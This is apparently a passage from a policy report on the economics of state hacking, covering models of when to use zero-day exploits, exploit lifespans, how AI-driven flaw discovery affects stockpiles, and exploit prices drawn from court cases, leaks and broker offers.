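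These rates are higher than RAND's even though Herr and colleagues could observe most flaws only for the weeks or months before a patch. They think they probably missed some duplicates, because people have little reason to report a flaw once a patch is out, and some projects don't record second reports. But flaws that researchers and automatic testing tools report are probably easier to find than those an intelligence agency chooses to keep. Chrome's 10.8% is therefore not an estimate of the yearly loss from a state's stockpile.

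One real stockpile provides a small piece of evidence. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits belonging to the US National Security Agency, and Herr and colleagues note that somebody had already found and patched one of the five serious flaws in the leak. They advise scepticism about the resulting 20% figure because nobody outside the agency knows how much of its stock those five represent.

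Measurements of Stealth are scarcer. Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which the average zero-day attack lasted 312 days. If the risk of exposure is constant, an exploit with that average life has about a 31% chance of lasting a year. The true figure for careful spies may be higher, because an average of known attacks leaves out those that nobody noticed. With a Stealth of 0.31 and either of RAND's estimates of Persistence, the best threshold in the die example is 3 or 4, so an agency would let between a third and a half of its opportunities pass.

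The kind of target also matters. Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, in *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, another RAND study, examined 233 known flaws. They seldom knew when a flaw had first entered the software, so they measured each flaw's lifespan from the last major update before its discovery to the release of the patch. Flaws in business systems such as email servers lasted 1,115 days on average. Minor updates, any of which might close a flaw, arrived every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

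Expiring exploits are also a budget item for the Marine Corps. Tierney and colleagues estimate that the Corps would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because they were unsure how long flaws last and how complex the weapons would be.

### Losses after the attack

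In *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, Paulson and Griffin object that the stakes in Axelrod and Iliev's model are too vague to measure, and think that decision-makers in a polarised political setting will call every situation high-stakes. They also object that the model treats each year's stakes as independent of the last, whereas a crisis today makes a crisis tomorrow more likely. Their main objection is that the model contains no explicit losses, such as the damage to relations between Germany and the United States after Germany discovered that somebody had tapped Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. They argue that leaving out such losses may encourage governments to attack early and often.

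Axelrod and Iliev do discuss political consequences, but as something the owner should include when estimating the gain. Paulson and Griffin give them a separate term. In their model the owner chooses a time τ at which to deploy the weapon, and its value is

V(τ) = (wP)^τ · G(τ) + Σ w^t · { E[G(t)] · S^(t−τ) + E[L(t)] · (1 − S^(t−τ)) }

The sum covers every period t after τ. G(t) is the gain in that period if the weapon is still working undetected. L(t), a negative number, is the loss in that period if the target has found the weapon. E is the expected value.

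Paulson and Griffin show that if gains and losses are constant or shrink steadily, a state should deploy the weapon immediately or never. Waiting reduces the chance of collecting the first gain, because somebody may find the flaw, but it doesn't make the later losses any smaller relative to the later gains. Delay therefore reduces the value of a worthwhile deployment and can't justify one that would do more harm than good now.

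For example, suppose the gain is 5 per period, Stealth is 0.5 and w is 0.9. If exposure reduces the attacker's payoff by 1 in every later period, immediate deployment is worth about 0.9 and the attacker should go ahead. If exposure reduces it by 2, deployment is worth about −7.3 and the attacker should abandon it. The exploit itself costs nothing in this example, so even a state that ignores the price of exploits could hold back if the consequences of discovery are large and lasting enough.

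The formula multiplies only the first gain by the chance that the weapon survives until deployment, so it wrongly counts later gains and losses even when the weapon no longer works. Applying the chance of survival to every term would fix this without changing the now-or-never rule.

Paulson and Griffin also simulate gains that rise or fall at random by a fixed step each period. With steps of 5, the best time to deploy was usually the last period they considered, and with steps of 50 it was usually near the start. But they found the best time in each of their 10,000 simulated histories by looking back over the whole history. A real agency would have to decide without knowing what came next, so the simulation does not give agencies a policy they could follow.

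Both pairs of researchers apply their models to the same four cases. The best known is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Axelrod and Iliev argue that it probably had low Persistence, because it relied on four zero-days, and good Stealth, because it escaped detection for 17 months. They conclude that these two traits and the high stakes favoured early use. Paulson and Griffin reach the same conclusion by setting Persistence at 0.2 and Stealth at 0.8.

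Neither number is based on measurement, and the two make little sense together, since using a weapon should not make it last longer. RAND's data also suggest a higher Persistence. If the worm needed all four zero-days and each had a Persistence between 0.87 and 0.94, the combination would have had about a 57% to 78% chance of lasting another year.

The explanations of the other cases are just as flexible. Iran's attack on 30,000 workstations at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012 had poor Stealth, so Axelrod and Iliev infer that Iran saw high stakes in showing that it could respond. China's routine espionage went on when the stakes seemed modest, which they explain by low Persistence or by high Stealth against careless targets. In their random simulation, Paulson and Griffin find that changing Persistence alone doesn't explain this espionage, but uncertain future gains might. In the fourth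 case, which involved no hacking, China cut off exports of rare-earth minerals during a dispute with Japan in 2010. Both pairs of researchers conclude that it should have waited. The models clarify what would make early use sensible, but they have so many adjustable quantities that the cases hardly test them.

### When AI finds flaws faster

Axelrod and Iliev reasoned that if more people searched for flaws, rediscovery would become more likely and Persistence would fall. Owners would then lower their thresholds and use their exploits sooner, and exploits would sell for less. AI that finds flaws should have the same effect. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the EU institutions, judges in *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* that the most powerful AI systems match and in some cases exceed human researchers at finding and exploiting flaws.

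In the die example, with Stealth at half of Persistence, lowering Persistence from 1.0 to 0.5 cuts the best available value from 7.69 to 4.52. The best threshold falls from 4 to 1 or 2, which give nearly the same value. Faster discovery therefore makes a stockpile less valuable and gives its owner a reason to use it on lesser targets.

However, a Persistence of 0.5 means that half of the stock becomes useless every year, about nine times RAND's median rate. Agencies waiting for rare crises would also be slow to change their behaviour. In the earlier example, with stakes of 100 in one year out of 20, waiting is still the better policy at a Persistence of 0.5, even though more than nine in ten exploits would become useless before they were used. Immediate use becomes better only when Persistence falls to around 0.3.

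Developers of Linux, the operating system that runs many of the world's servers, have seen rediscovery increase sharply. The Linux maintainer Willy Tarreau wrote, in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, that the security list for the kernel, the core of the system, used to receive two or three reports a week. By early 2026 it was receiving five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, two people were reporting the same bug, which he said had never happened before. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Greg KH, 2026) describes different groups reporting the same kernel flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix.

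The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* page now requires anyone who finds a bug with AI to treat it as public, because several researchers tend to find such bugs around the same time, often on the same day. People who report these bugs must still keep any working attack code private.

These accounts show that a flaw which a common AI tool can find has a very low Persistence. They don't give a yearly rate for the flaws that states already hold. According to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*, Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, blamed the duplication on "different people finding the same things with the same tools." A flaw that an agency's experts found by another method may not be among the ones these tools find.

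Still, some old flaws that survived years of human review are now coming to light. *AI closes vulnerability window as zero-day exploits surge* (Geenens, 2026) cites a 27-year-old flaw that a frontier model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Geenens, an executive at the security company Radware, makes much the same argument as Axelrod and Iliev, that an owner who expects somebody else to find a flaw will use it sooner.

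Geenens also reports figures from the Zero Day Clock project, which measures the average time from a flaw's publication to the first detected attack. That average fell from 21.5 days in 2025 to minus eight hours by 23 July 2026, so the first detected attack now comes, on average, before publication. More than 80% of the exploits detected in attacks were zero-days. This fits the prediction of earlier use, but the figures cover criminals as well as states and do not show how long anyone had held an exploit before using it. Better detection of zero-day attacks could also have contributed to the drop.

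Vlcek argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that AI makes the hardest flaws more valuable. If everybody asks the same few models the same question, the flaws those models find stop being exclusive almost immediately. The flaws that remain are scarcer, and the highest prices brokers offer for exploits have risen. Vlcek says that different AI tools analyzing the same code produce findings that barely overlap. His company, AISLE, sells one such tool and so benefits if customers believe that ordinary models miss a lot. AISLE reports finding six flaws in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, after OpenAI and Anthropic found none.

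Rising prices for the most expensive exploits contradict Axelrod and Iliev's prediction that exploits would become cheaper, but their model values each exploit separately. If AI exposes nine of the ten known ways into a phone, the tenth becomes more valuable to anyone who needs access. Prices could also be rising because manufacturers have made phones harder to attack, so they are only indirect evidence about AI.

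The Linux reports and Vlcek's argument are compatible if AI can find the flaws behind some exploits but not others. An agency could run widely available models on the software its exploits target and see which of the flaws they find. It would have good reason to use the exploits for those flaws soon and save the rest, at least until a stronger model appeared.

AI may also change Stealth. If it helps defenders notice intrusions, each use becomes more likely to expose the exploit, which raises the threshold for using it. But an agency can also use AI to replace the exploits it loses. In RAND's collection, more than 70% of exploits took a month or less to develop, even before today's models. The easier an exploit is to replace, the less an agency gives up by using it on a minor target. A misuse safeguard that makes it harder for a state to find replacements with a frontier model would therefore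 discourage some attacks, even if the state could easily afford them.

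## What budgets, price lists and court records show

What a state loses by exposing an exploit depends on the price of a replacement and the size of its budget. Governments keep both secret, but court cases, leaked files and a few official disclosures reveal some figures. Brokers, who buy exploits from their developers and resell them, also advertise what they will pay. Journalists often quote these offers, although an offer is weaker evidence than a sale.

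*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), an unsigned compilation, collects about 150 prices and grades them by type of source. Sales confirmed in court rank highest, followed by leaked invoices and official disclosures, while brokers' offers rank near the bottom. The grading is not always consistent. A $55 million Saudi spyware purchase appears in the table of confirmed sales even though the figure comes from anonymous sources, so individual prices warrant some caution.

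### Eight stolen exploits

The case of Peter Williams produced an unusually detailed court record of exploit sales. Williams, an Australian, became general manager of Trenchant, a US defence contractor that makes exploits for the United States and its allies. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he admitted stealing eight exploit components over three years. He sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker that publicly names the Russian government as a customer. On 24 February 2026, a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

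Court papers described in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* give the terms of several contracts. Williams sold the first exploit in 2022 for about $240,000. In December 2023 he signed a contract for $2 million, in line with a reward that Operation Zero had advertised three months earlier. In June 2025 he agreed to sell another exploit for $300,000 upfront and two later payments of $100,000. The later payments in his contracts generally depended on the code continuing to work. In one case he also agreed to at least three months of support for $10,000 a month.

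A broker that pays for an exploit in stages loses less if the flaw is soon patched, because the seller bears part of the risk. If the software's maker had fixed the flaw soon after the June 2025 sale, Operation Zero might have lost $300,000 rather than $500,000.

The contracts were worth up to $4 million, and Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. He received an average of about $162,000 for each of the eight exploits. That average understates the price of a lasting exploit, because some payments were still to come when the FBI confronted him. The average contract promised about $500,000.

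Neither figure shows what any government paid. Operation Zero resold some of the tools to at least one other buyer, and Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold. A broker with several customers for the same exploit can charge each of them less than it paid for the exploit, or more if they have no other supplier. Williams's lawyer told the court that Operation Zero also had commercial customers, and that prosecutors had no evidence that Williams knew or intended that it would resell the tools to the Russian government.

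The price was low compared with what Trenchant lost. Williams told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about $35 million to his employer, and prosecutors asked for that sum in restitution. Zero Day reported in May 2026 that the judge ordered him to pay $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. Lost business is not a measure of what the tools cost to develop. But a thief has no development cost to recover, so he can sell for much less than the maker. A state that buys stolen exploits therefore avoids part of the rising cost of finding flaws.

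On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and five associated people and companies, according to MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. One of the five was a company Zelenyuk had set up in the United Arab Emirates. The U.S. Department of State judged in *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) that he had probably done so partly to get around US sanctions on Russian bank accounts.

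### A contractor that has to make money

i-Soon, a Chinese company, hacks for China's security services and sells them hacking tools. In February 2024 somebody posted more than 570 of its internal files online. A year later, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against eight people who had worked for i-Soon and two Chinese police officers. The charges are allegations, the ten defendants remain at large, and the Chinese embassy in Washington called the accusations a "smear", according to Fortune (2025).

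According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment*, i-Soon charged about $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into, and more for analysing the contents. Its customers included at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security, which handles foreign intelligence, and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. At times the company had more than 100 employees. Its revenue reached tens of millions of dollars in 2021, and its executives expected about $75 million by 2025.

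The leaked files describe a less prosperous business. i-Soon appears to have earned $55,000 for data from Vietnam's economy ministry. The China analyst Dakota Cary called that price "pretty damn cheap" in an interview with The Record, and thought defenders should try to push such prices as high as possible. Many of the hackers earned less than $1,000 a month, according to The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024).

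In *The i-Soon-Leaks* (2024), Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, analysed leaked chats from the company i-Soon and found complaints about stagnant wages, intense competition and a shortage of qualified staff. i-Soon also had trouble selling what it stole. It offered clients a sample of data about NATO's Secretary General, but they were not interested. In another chat, employees discussed the rising price of logins for FBI networks, which the company apparently bought on the black market.

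i-Soon is therefore a state-sponsored attacker with a profit constraint. Herley's condition for criminals applies to it, with the bureau's fee as the gain. At $1,000 a month, a $10,000 fee covers ten months of one hacker's pay. If better security meant that each successful break-in took 20 months of work, i-Soon would lose money on its cheapest inboxes but could still profit from those worth $75,000. The bureau could offer a higher fee, but a fixed budget would then buy fewer inboxes.

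Cost constrains attackers most when nobody has ordered the work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims*, i-Soon sometimes hacked on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy the data. If it found none, it bore the whole cost. Sales to other buyers can reduce that loss. The department's *Justice Department Charges 12 Chinese Contract Hackers and Law Enforcement Officers* describes contractors selling third parties the data that the Chinese government does not want.

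Two failures described in the indictment show how ordinary defences affect such attackers. In 2017, i-Soon sent deceptive emails to more than 100 accounts at the US Defense Intelligence Agency and got into none of them. In 2018, a former employee tried to get into about 63 accounts at the Department of Commerce and its trade agency. He failed partly because the trade agency used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password. i-Soon advertised tools that could get past this check in some cases, but the check costs an office very little.

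The company also could not cut its costs by sending everybody the same email. Its first rule for deceptive emails, repeated three times, was "No batch sending", because repeated messages are easier to detect. Unlike a spammer, it had to work on one victim at a time to avoid detection.

### A leaked budget and leaked invoices

The best direct evidence of a rich state's spending is the secret US intelligence budget for 2013, which the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It allotted $25.1 million to the National Security Agency (NSA) for covert purchases of software vulnerabilities. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* estimates that this would have bought 100 to 600 exploits at the prices of the time, $40,000 to $250,000 each.

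The budget included much more money for using vulnerabilities than for buying them. Barton Gellman and Ellen Nakashima reported in the Washington Post in August 2013 that it provided $652 million for GENIE, a programme for breaking into foreign networks and leaving hidden software, called implants, on computers and network equipment. The money for buying vulnerabilities was equivalent to about 4% of that. GENIE had 1,870 staff, yet in 2011 it made full use of only 8,448 of the 68,975 machines with its active implants. The need for human operators had limited the programme, and the NSA was building an automated system to manage more implants.

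Government buyers also haggle. In a case that the security researcher Charlie Miller described in 2007, one US agency offered $80,000 for a Linux exploit if it worked on a particular version of the system. The agency and the seller eventually settled on $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000. The price depended on who was buying and what they needed, even though both agencies belonged to the same rich government.

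Hacking Team, an Italian commercial surveillance vendor (a company that sells intrusion tools to governments), also bought exploits. An intruder published 400 gigabytes of its files in 2015, and they record some of the prices. The company paid a Russian researcher $45,000, $40,000 and $39,000 for three exploits of Flash, a program that played video and animations in web browsers, and he remained free to sell them to others. For exclusive rights to an Adobe Reader exploit, Hacking Team bargained the seller down from $100,000 to $80,500. It got a Windows exploit for $95,000 instead of $150,000.

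Hacking Team charged Sudan's intelligence service €960,000 for its spyware in 2012, billing half of it in a separate instalment. Morocco's security service spent about €3.2 million between 2009 and 2015, and Mexican agencies spent about €5.8 million. The company took in roughly €40 million from 70 government clients over 12 years, an average of about €570,000 each.

A vendor that sells the same exploit to many governments makes zero-days affordable to those that could not develop them. If 30 customers split the cost of a $45,000 exploit, each pays $1,500. But one careless customer can expose the exploit and spoil it for the rest.

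NSO Group, the Israeli company behind the phone spyware Pegasus, charged a fixed fee of $500,000 for installation and $650,000 for the first ten iPhones or Android phones, according to a price list that leaked in 2016. Customers could then add phones in bundles at a lower price per phone.

| Phones under surveillance | Total price | Average price per phone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $1.15 million | $115,000 |
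| 20 | $1.30 million | $65,000 |
| 60 | $1.65 million | $27,500 |
| 110 | $1.95 million | about $17,700 |

At these prices, a government with $1 million could not afford to spy on even the first ten phones. A government that had already paid for those ten could add another 100 for $8,000 each. The entry fee therefore kept out the poorest buyers, but an existing customer could spy on one more journalist at little extra cost.

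Official disclosures suggest that some governments spent far more than the entry fee. Mexico's government said in July 2021 that its agencies had spent $61 million on Pegasus under 31 contracts. Ghana's communications regulator agreed to pay $8 million through a reseller, which was to pay NSO $5.5 million. A country without direct access to the supplier may therefore pay about 45% more than the supplier charges.

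US procurement records show that Immigration and Customs Enforcement bought $4.95 million of products in 2021 and $11.11 million in 2025 from Cellebrite, which makes equipment for opening seized phones. The records do not show how much of the increase came from higher prices and how much from larger orders, but the agency's budget for such tools was clearly not fixed.

### Advertised prices

Zerodium, a broker founded by former managers of the French exploit seller Vupen, published a price list in November 2015. Its top offers were for a full chain, a set of exploits that together take over a phone. Other brokers followed with higher offers.

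| Date | Broker | Highest advertised offer for a phone exploit |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Zerodium | $500,000 for an iPhone, briefly raised to $1 million |
| September 2016 | Zerodium | $1.5 million for an iPhone |
| 2019 | Zerodium | $2 million for an iPhone, $2.5 million for an Android phone |
| 2019 | Crowdfense | $3 million for either |
| September 2023 | Operation Zero | $20 million for either |
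| April 2024 | Crowdfense | $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone, $5 million for an Android phone |
| 2025 | Advance Security Solutions | $20 million |

The last of these brokers operated from the United Arab Emirates. The US government sanctioned it together with Operation Zero, according to *Treasury sanctions Russian zero day broker accused of buying exploits* (2026). Even the highest-paying brokers offered much less for products that were less than ideal. Operation Zero offered up to $4 million for an exploit chain against the messaging app Telegram in March 2025, and $500,000 for flaws in Apple's iOS 26 that November, according to Bloomingbit.

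The price a broker advertises for an exploit is the most it offers to pay. The broker may never receive an exploit that meets all its conditions, and advertising a large number attracts sellers and publicity. The actual sale price depends on how reliable the exploit is and whether the buyer gets it exclusively, and the broker takes a commission from it. In 2012, for example, a seller who got $250,000 for an iPhone exploit gave the broker 15%, leaving $212,500.

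Around 2011 to 2013, specialist firms sold subscriptions that provided some 25 zero-day exploits a year for about $2.5 million, or $100,000 each. Subscribers don't choose every flaw and may receive the same ones as other customers, but the firm supplies new exploits to replace those that patches disable. The NSA bought a 12-month subscription from Vupen in 2012, but the government blacked out the price before releasing the contract.

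Mixing different types of price leads to mistakes. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* argues that brokers usually pay 30% to 70% of their advertised ceilings, and as an illustration compares Operation Zero's $20 million offer with the $162,000 average that Williams received. But $162,000 is less than 1% of $20 million, and Williams sold components, some of which may have been useless against phones. His $2 million contract was consistent with the broker's advertised reward for that type of exploit. The case suggests that some advertised offers are genuine, but it provides little evidence about the largest ones.

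The long rise in offers probably reflects harder targets, since phone makers have added many protections. Different brokers set the $500,000 and $20 million figures, and neither is a recorded sale, so the increase doesn't show that states now pay forty times as much.

### Flaws that China gets without paying

A government can also obtain flaws by law. Regulations that took effect in China in September 2021 require makers of network products to report any flaw in their products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Cary and Kristin Del Rosso traced how the ministry shares these reports with other bodies, including one that belongs to the Ministry of State Security.

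An intelligence agency with access to the reports pays nothing for the flaws. It still has to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and quickly, because the maker already knows about the flaw and may patch it within weeks. The maker's knowledge also means that the flaw is, strictly speaking, no longer a zero-day. In Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, these flaws have low Persistence, which makes them better suited to immediate use than to a stockpile.

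The i-Soon leak is separate evidence that Chinese agencies distribute flaws outside the market. The Ministry of Public Security gave companies access to demonstration code for zero-days, according to Taipei Times (2024), and i-Soon's executives debated how to get it. Zero-days also regularly surface at an annual hacking competition that the Chinese state sponsors. The leaked chats suggest that access was limited, so a contractor outside the favoured group would still have had to buy its exploits or find them itself. The chats do not establish that any of the ministry's flaws came from the reporting rule.

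Making flaws harder to find raises costs less for China's agencies than for a state that buys them all from brokers. Quick patching works against both because it shortens how long a reported flaw is useful.

### What Stuxnet cost

The price of exploits is only part of the cost of a difficult operation. Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, used four zero-days in Windows. Windows exploits sold for an estimated $60,000 to $120,000 each in 2012, so four would have cost $240,000 to $480,000. That is less than the $900,000 that the FBI paid the company Azimuth to unlock a single iPhone in 2016, according to the Washington Post.

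In *The Economics of Cyberwar*, Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, infers from the four zero-days that a target as well protected as the centrifuge plant required that many, and that the attackers had many more in reserve. The attackers also had to know in detail how the plant's systems worked. Small changes in a target's software or settings can make an attack useless, so they would have needed to keep that knowledge up to date. The inference about a reserve is plausible, but an attacker might also use its last four exploits on a target it valued enough.

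Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security, compares attackers and defenders in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) by subtracting what an operation costs each side from its value to that side. She argues that the cost depends mainly on the organisational skill needed to create and manage complex technology, and therefore more on people than on code. She concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran to defend against it.

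However, she also estimated that the benefits each side saw were about a hundred times the costs, and thought decision-makers probably hadn't paid much attention to cost. At that ratio, if the attackers' costs had been ten times higher, the expected benefit would still have been ten times the cost. This strongly supports the view that cost doesn't deter states, at least where a rival's nuclear programme is at stake. But the value of delaying such a programme is hard to estimate, and few targets are worth nearly as much.

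Most state espionage takes less effort than the most sophisticated attacks. Bellovin notes that much of the spying attributed to China used ordinary tools, and that an intrusion into a US Navy network attributed to Iran apparently used a common technique against old systems. Better maintenance would have made both more expensive. He concludes that good defences can succeed against all but the strongest attackers.

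Bellovin also argues that keeping long-term access to many targets is expensive, so poorer attackers can do less of it. An implant meant for a future conflict does no harm until someone uses it, so defenders have time to look for it with thorough scans that would be too expensive to run every day. Reinstalling software at irregular intervals may remove an undetected implant, and the attacker then has to spend more money to get back in.

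### Spending that stays secret

The public figures probably understate what states spend. The NSA's $25.1 million covered flaws bought from outside but not the salaries of staff who find flaws themselves. No leak of comparable detail has revealed the hacking budget of China, Russia or Israel. The $10,000 that i-Soon's customers paid per inbox was for successes only, and it excludes the cost of the customers' own staff and of any failures that the company absorbed.

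Leaks and court records also skew the sample toward companies that failed to protect their files and sellers who got caught. Careful suppliers may sell better exploits at higher prices without leaving a public trace. Trenchant's account of its losses is under seal. According to the BfV, China made information about government contracts a state secret after the i-Soon leak. Prices from the older leaks will therefore be hard to update.

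### Large budgets and small ones

Even these incomplete figures show that the same price burdens some attackers far more than others. An exploit at the $2 million price in Williams's contract would have used three-quarters of the estimated $2.7 million that Herley's spam network earned its owners, but about 8% of the NSA's 2013 budget for buying vulnerabilities and 0.3% of GENIE's.

The NSA's purchasing budget could have paid for at least 100 iPhone exploits at the estimated 2012 prices of $100,000 to $250,000 each, but only three to five at Crowdfense's 2024 offers. This comparison mixes estimates with offers and ignores any growth in the budget, but a price rise of this size would force an agency to find more money, build more exploits itself or use fewer of them.

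Higher prices constrain poorer governments sooner. In 2012, Egypt paid Hacking Team €58,000 for access to its exploits, less than Hacking Team itself paid for one exclusive Windows exploit. A customer with that budget depends on a vendor that can spread the cost across many governments. If defences or legal pressure raised the vendor's costs, the customer would have to pay more or watch fewer people, while the NSA could turn to its own staff.

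Both the richest and the cheapest of these attackers were short of skilled workers. GENIE lacked the operators to make full use of seven-eighths of its implants, and i-Soon, which paid some of its hackers less than $1,000 a month, struggled to find qualified people. A frontier model that could do part of this work would be valuable to either of them. i-Soon would need a cheap one, because it would save no money if replacing one junior hacker with a model cost more than $1,000 a month.

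## What state intruders are observed to do

In recorded intrusions, state-linked teams routinely rely on deceptive emails and on flaws that the victim may already have patched. This suggests that cost matters to states, because a team that could replace any exploit at will would use its best tools against every target. However, the records are incomplete, and expensive operations are the most likely to be missing.

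### Twelve years of campaigns

The largest public test is *Software Updates Strategies* (Di Tizio, Armellini and Massacci, 2022), which uses more than 500 technical reports and blog posts to document 352 campaigns by 86 groups between 2008 and January 2020. Two researchers extracted the details of each campaign separately, and a third settled their disagreements. The groups come from a public list of advanced persistent threats. Most groups on such lists have suspected links to states, but a few, such as FIN8, are criminal gangs.

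| What the reports recorded | Campaigns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No software flaw | 190 | 54% |
| Only flaws that were already public | 119 | 34% |
| At least one flaw that was not yet public | 43 | 12% |

Not all 43 campaigns in the last row are zero-day attacks, because software makers sometimes release a patch before the flaw appears in the public database. But for 38 of the campaigns with no recorded flaw, the reports do not establish how the intruders got in. Even if all 38 relied on zero-days, the share would rise only to 23%.

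Attackers sent deceptive messages to specific people in 252 of the campaigns, and in nearly half of these they also exploited a software flaw. In August 2014, for example, the group APT12 emailed a Taiwanese ministry a Word document that exploited a flaw catalogued in 2012.

Attackers first used about 40% of the flaws in the data before publication, but only 12% of campaigns used an unpublished flaw. The shares differ partly because groups keep using a flaw after it becomes public, and other groups start using it. The work-averse criminals whom Allodi and colleagues studied reuse flaws in a similar way. Three groups, Stealth Falcon, PLATINUM and APT17, were exceptions and mostly preferred unpublished flaws.

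### Whether patching helps

If these groups always used zero-days, installing patches faster would not help a company. Di Tizio and colleagues checked this by simulating a company that used five common products, including Microsoft Office and Adobe's Flash Player, and comparing the versions it had installed with the versions that real campaigns could exploit.

| Update policy | Updates installed over 12 years | Campaigns that could succeed |
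|---|---|---|
| Every update, at once | 360 | 22–58% |
| Every update, after one month | 357 | 58–64% |
| Only in response to published flaws, after one month | 44 | 61–67% |
| Every update, after three months | 350 | 72–75% |
| Every update, after seven months | 337 | 86–88% |

The ranges are wide because the researchers usually knew only the month of an attack. When a company patched in the same month as an attack, the researchers calculated the lower figure as if the patch came first and the higher figure as if the attack did.

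Patching speed makes a large difference at the extremes. A company that waited seven months to update was open to almost nine in ten campaigns, while one that always patched in time was open to about two in ten. A company that updated only when somebody published a flaw did nearly as well as one that installed every update a month late, with an eighth of the work.

The simulation replays old attacks, so the attackers in it cannot react. A real group that found its target fully patched might send a more convincing email, steal a password or use an exploit it had been saving. Patching also would not have stopped the 190 campaigns that involved no known flaw. The results therefore show that patches would have blocked many of the tools these groups chose, but not that patches would have kept the groups out.

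### Where the zero-days go

Google publishes a yearly count of the zero-days that attackers are known to have used. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) gives the record as 106, in 2021. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Reveal 75 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities Exploited in 2024* (2025) gives the count for 2022 as 63. The latest review, *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), gives 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025.

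These are counts of flaws, and an attacker may use one flaw against a single person or thousands of companies. The counts show who uses zero-days and against what, but not what share of state operations rely on them.

For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days in 2025 to commercial surveillance vendors and their customers than to governments' own espionage groups. We would expect this if most governments rely on vendors because they can't afford to develop exploits alone. Among the espionage groups, those linked to China used the most zero-days, at least ten, up from five in 2024.

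Criminals used nine zero-days, so attackers who have to consider cost use them too. In one case, extortionists exploited Oracle's business software weeks before a patch existed, stole data from numerous organisations and emailed threats to their executives. A zero-day that gives access to so many companies at once can pay for itself.

Of the 90 flaws, 43 were in products made for businesses, the highest number and share so far. About half of those were in security and networking products. Just over half of the zero-days attributed to state espionage groups targeted security appliances and "edge devices", such as the routers and gateways that connect an organisation to the internet.

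Edge devices such as routers usually can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. In the terms of Axelrod and Iliev's timing model, an exploit used on one has high Stealth, so the attacker loses little by using it. This helps explain why an agency that saves its exploits elsewhere, more to avoid exposing them than to save money, might use them freely on routers.

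Defences also seem to influence the choice of target. Browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022. Charrier and colleagues think this is partly because browsers are better protected, but add that attackers have also become better at hiding. On phones, some attackers responded to new protections by combining three or more flaws in one attack, because a phone's contents were worth the extra effort to them.

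Chinese groups appear to have found ways to make exploits cheaper. Separate teams increasingly use the same flaws soon after disclosure, which suggests that they share exploits instead of each developing its own. In a 2025 campaign using malware called BRICKSTORM, intruders linked to China also stole intellectual property from technology companies, possibly including source code. Having the source code would let them look for new flaws in a product more cheaply.

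Exploits may have become more common since the Trento data ended in 2020. Charrier and colleagues report that exploited flaws are now the most frequent way in among the incidents that Google's Mandiant division investigates, ahead of stolen passwords and phishing. The 54% figure for campaigns without a known flaw may therefore be out of date. However, Mandiant's incidents include crimes, and the flaws include old ones, so the finding does not show that states now usually start with a zero-day.

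### What practitioners say

Rob Joyce, then head of the NSA's hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations, described the same habits from the attacker's side in a rare public talk, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers* (Joyce, 2016). As The Register (2016) reported, he said it was "not that common" for states to run their operations on zero-days. He said persistence and focus were enough against a large corporate network, because other routes were "easier, less risky, and more productive". He recommended automatic patching because unpatched known flaws were one of those routes.

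Joyce's reasons correspond closely to the quantities in the fixed-budget and timing models, though only ease has much to do with money. An easier route costs less per attempt, a less risky one is less likely to expose the team or its tools, and a more productive one yields more for the same effort.

Joyce also had a reason to play down zero-days, because critics were accusing his agency of keeping flaws secret when it should have reported them. Schneier (2016), in *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, repeats Joyce's claim that stealing login details is more fruitful than using zero-days, but is sceptical of it. The NSA's leaked 2013 budget supports the claim to some extent, because only a small share went to buying vulnerabilities.

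Phil Venables, a former security chief at Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud, often reminds defenders that attackers have bosses and budgets too. An operator who wants to use a $2 million exploit on a minor official may have to justify it to a manager with other plans for it. Venables bases this maxim on experience and offers no measurements, but talk of "unlimited" states does overlook that the person choosing the tool usually can't pay almost any price, even if the government could.

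### Volt Typhoon and ordinary tools

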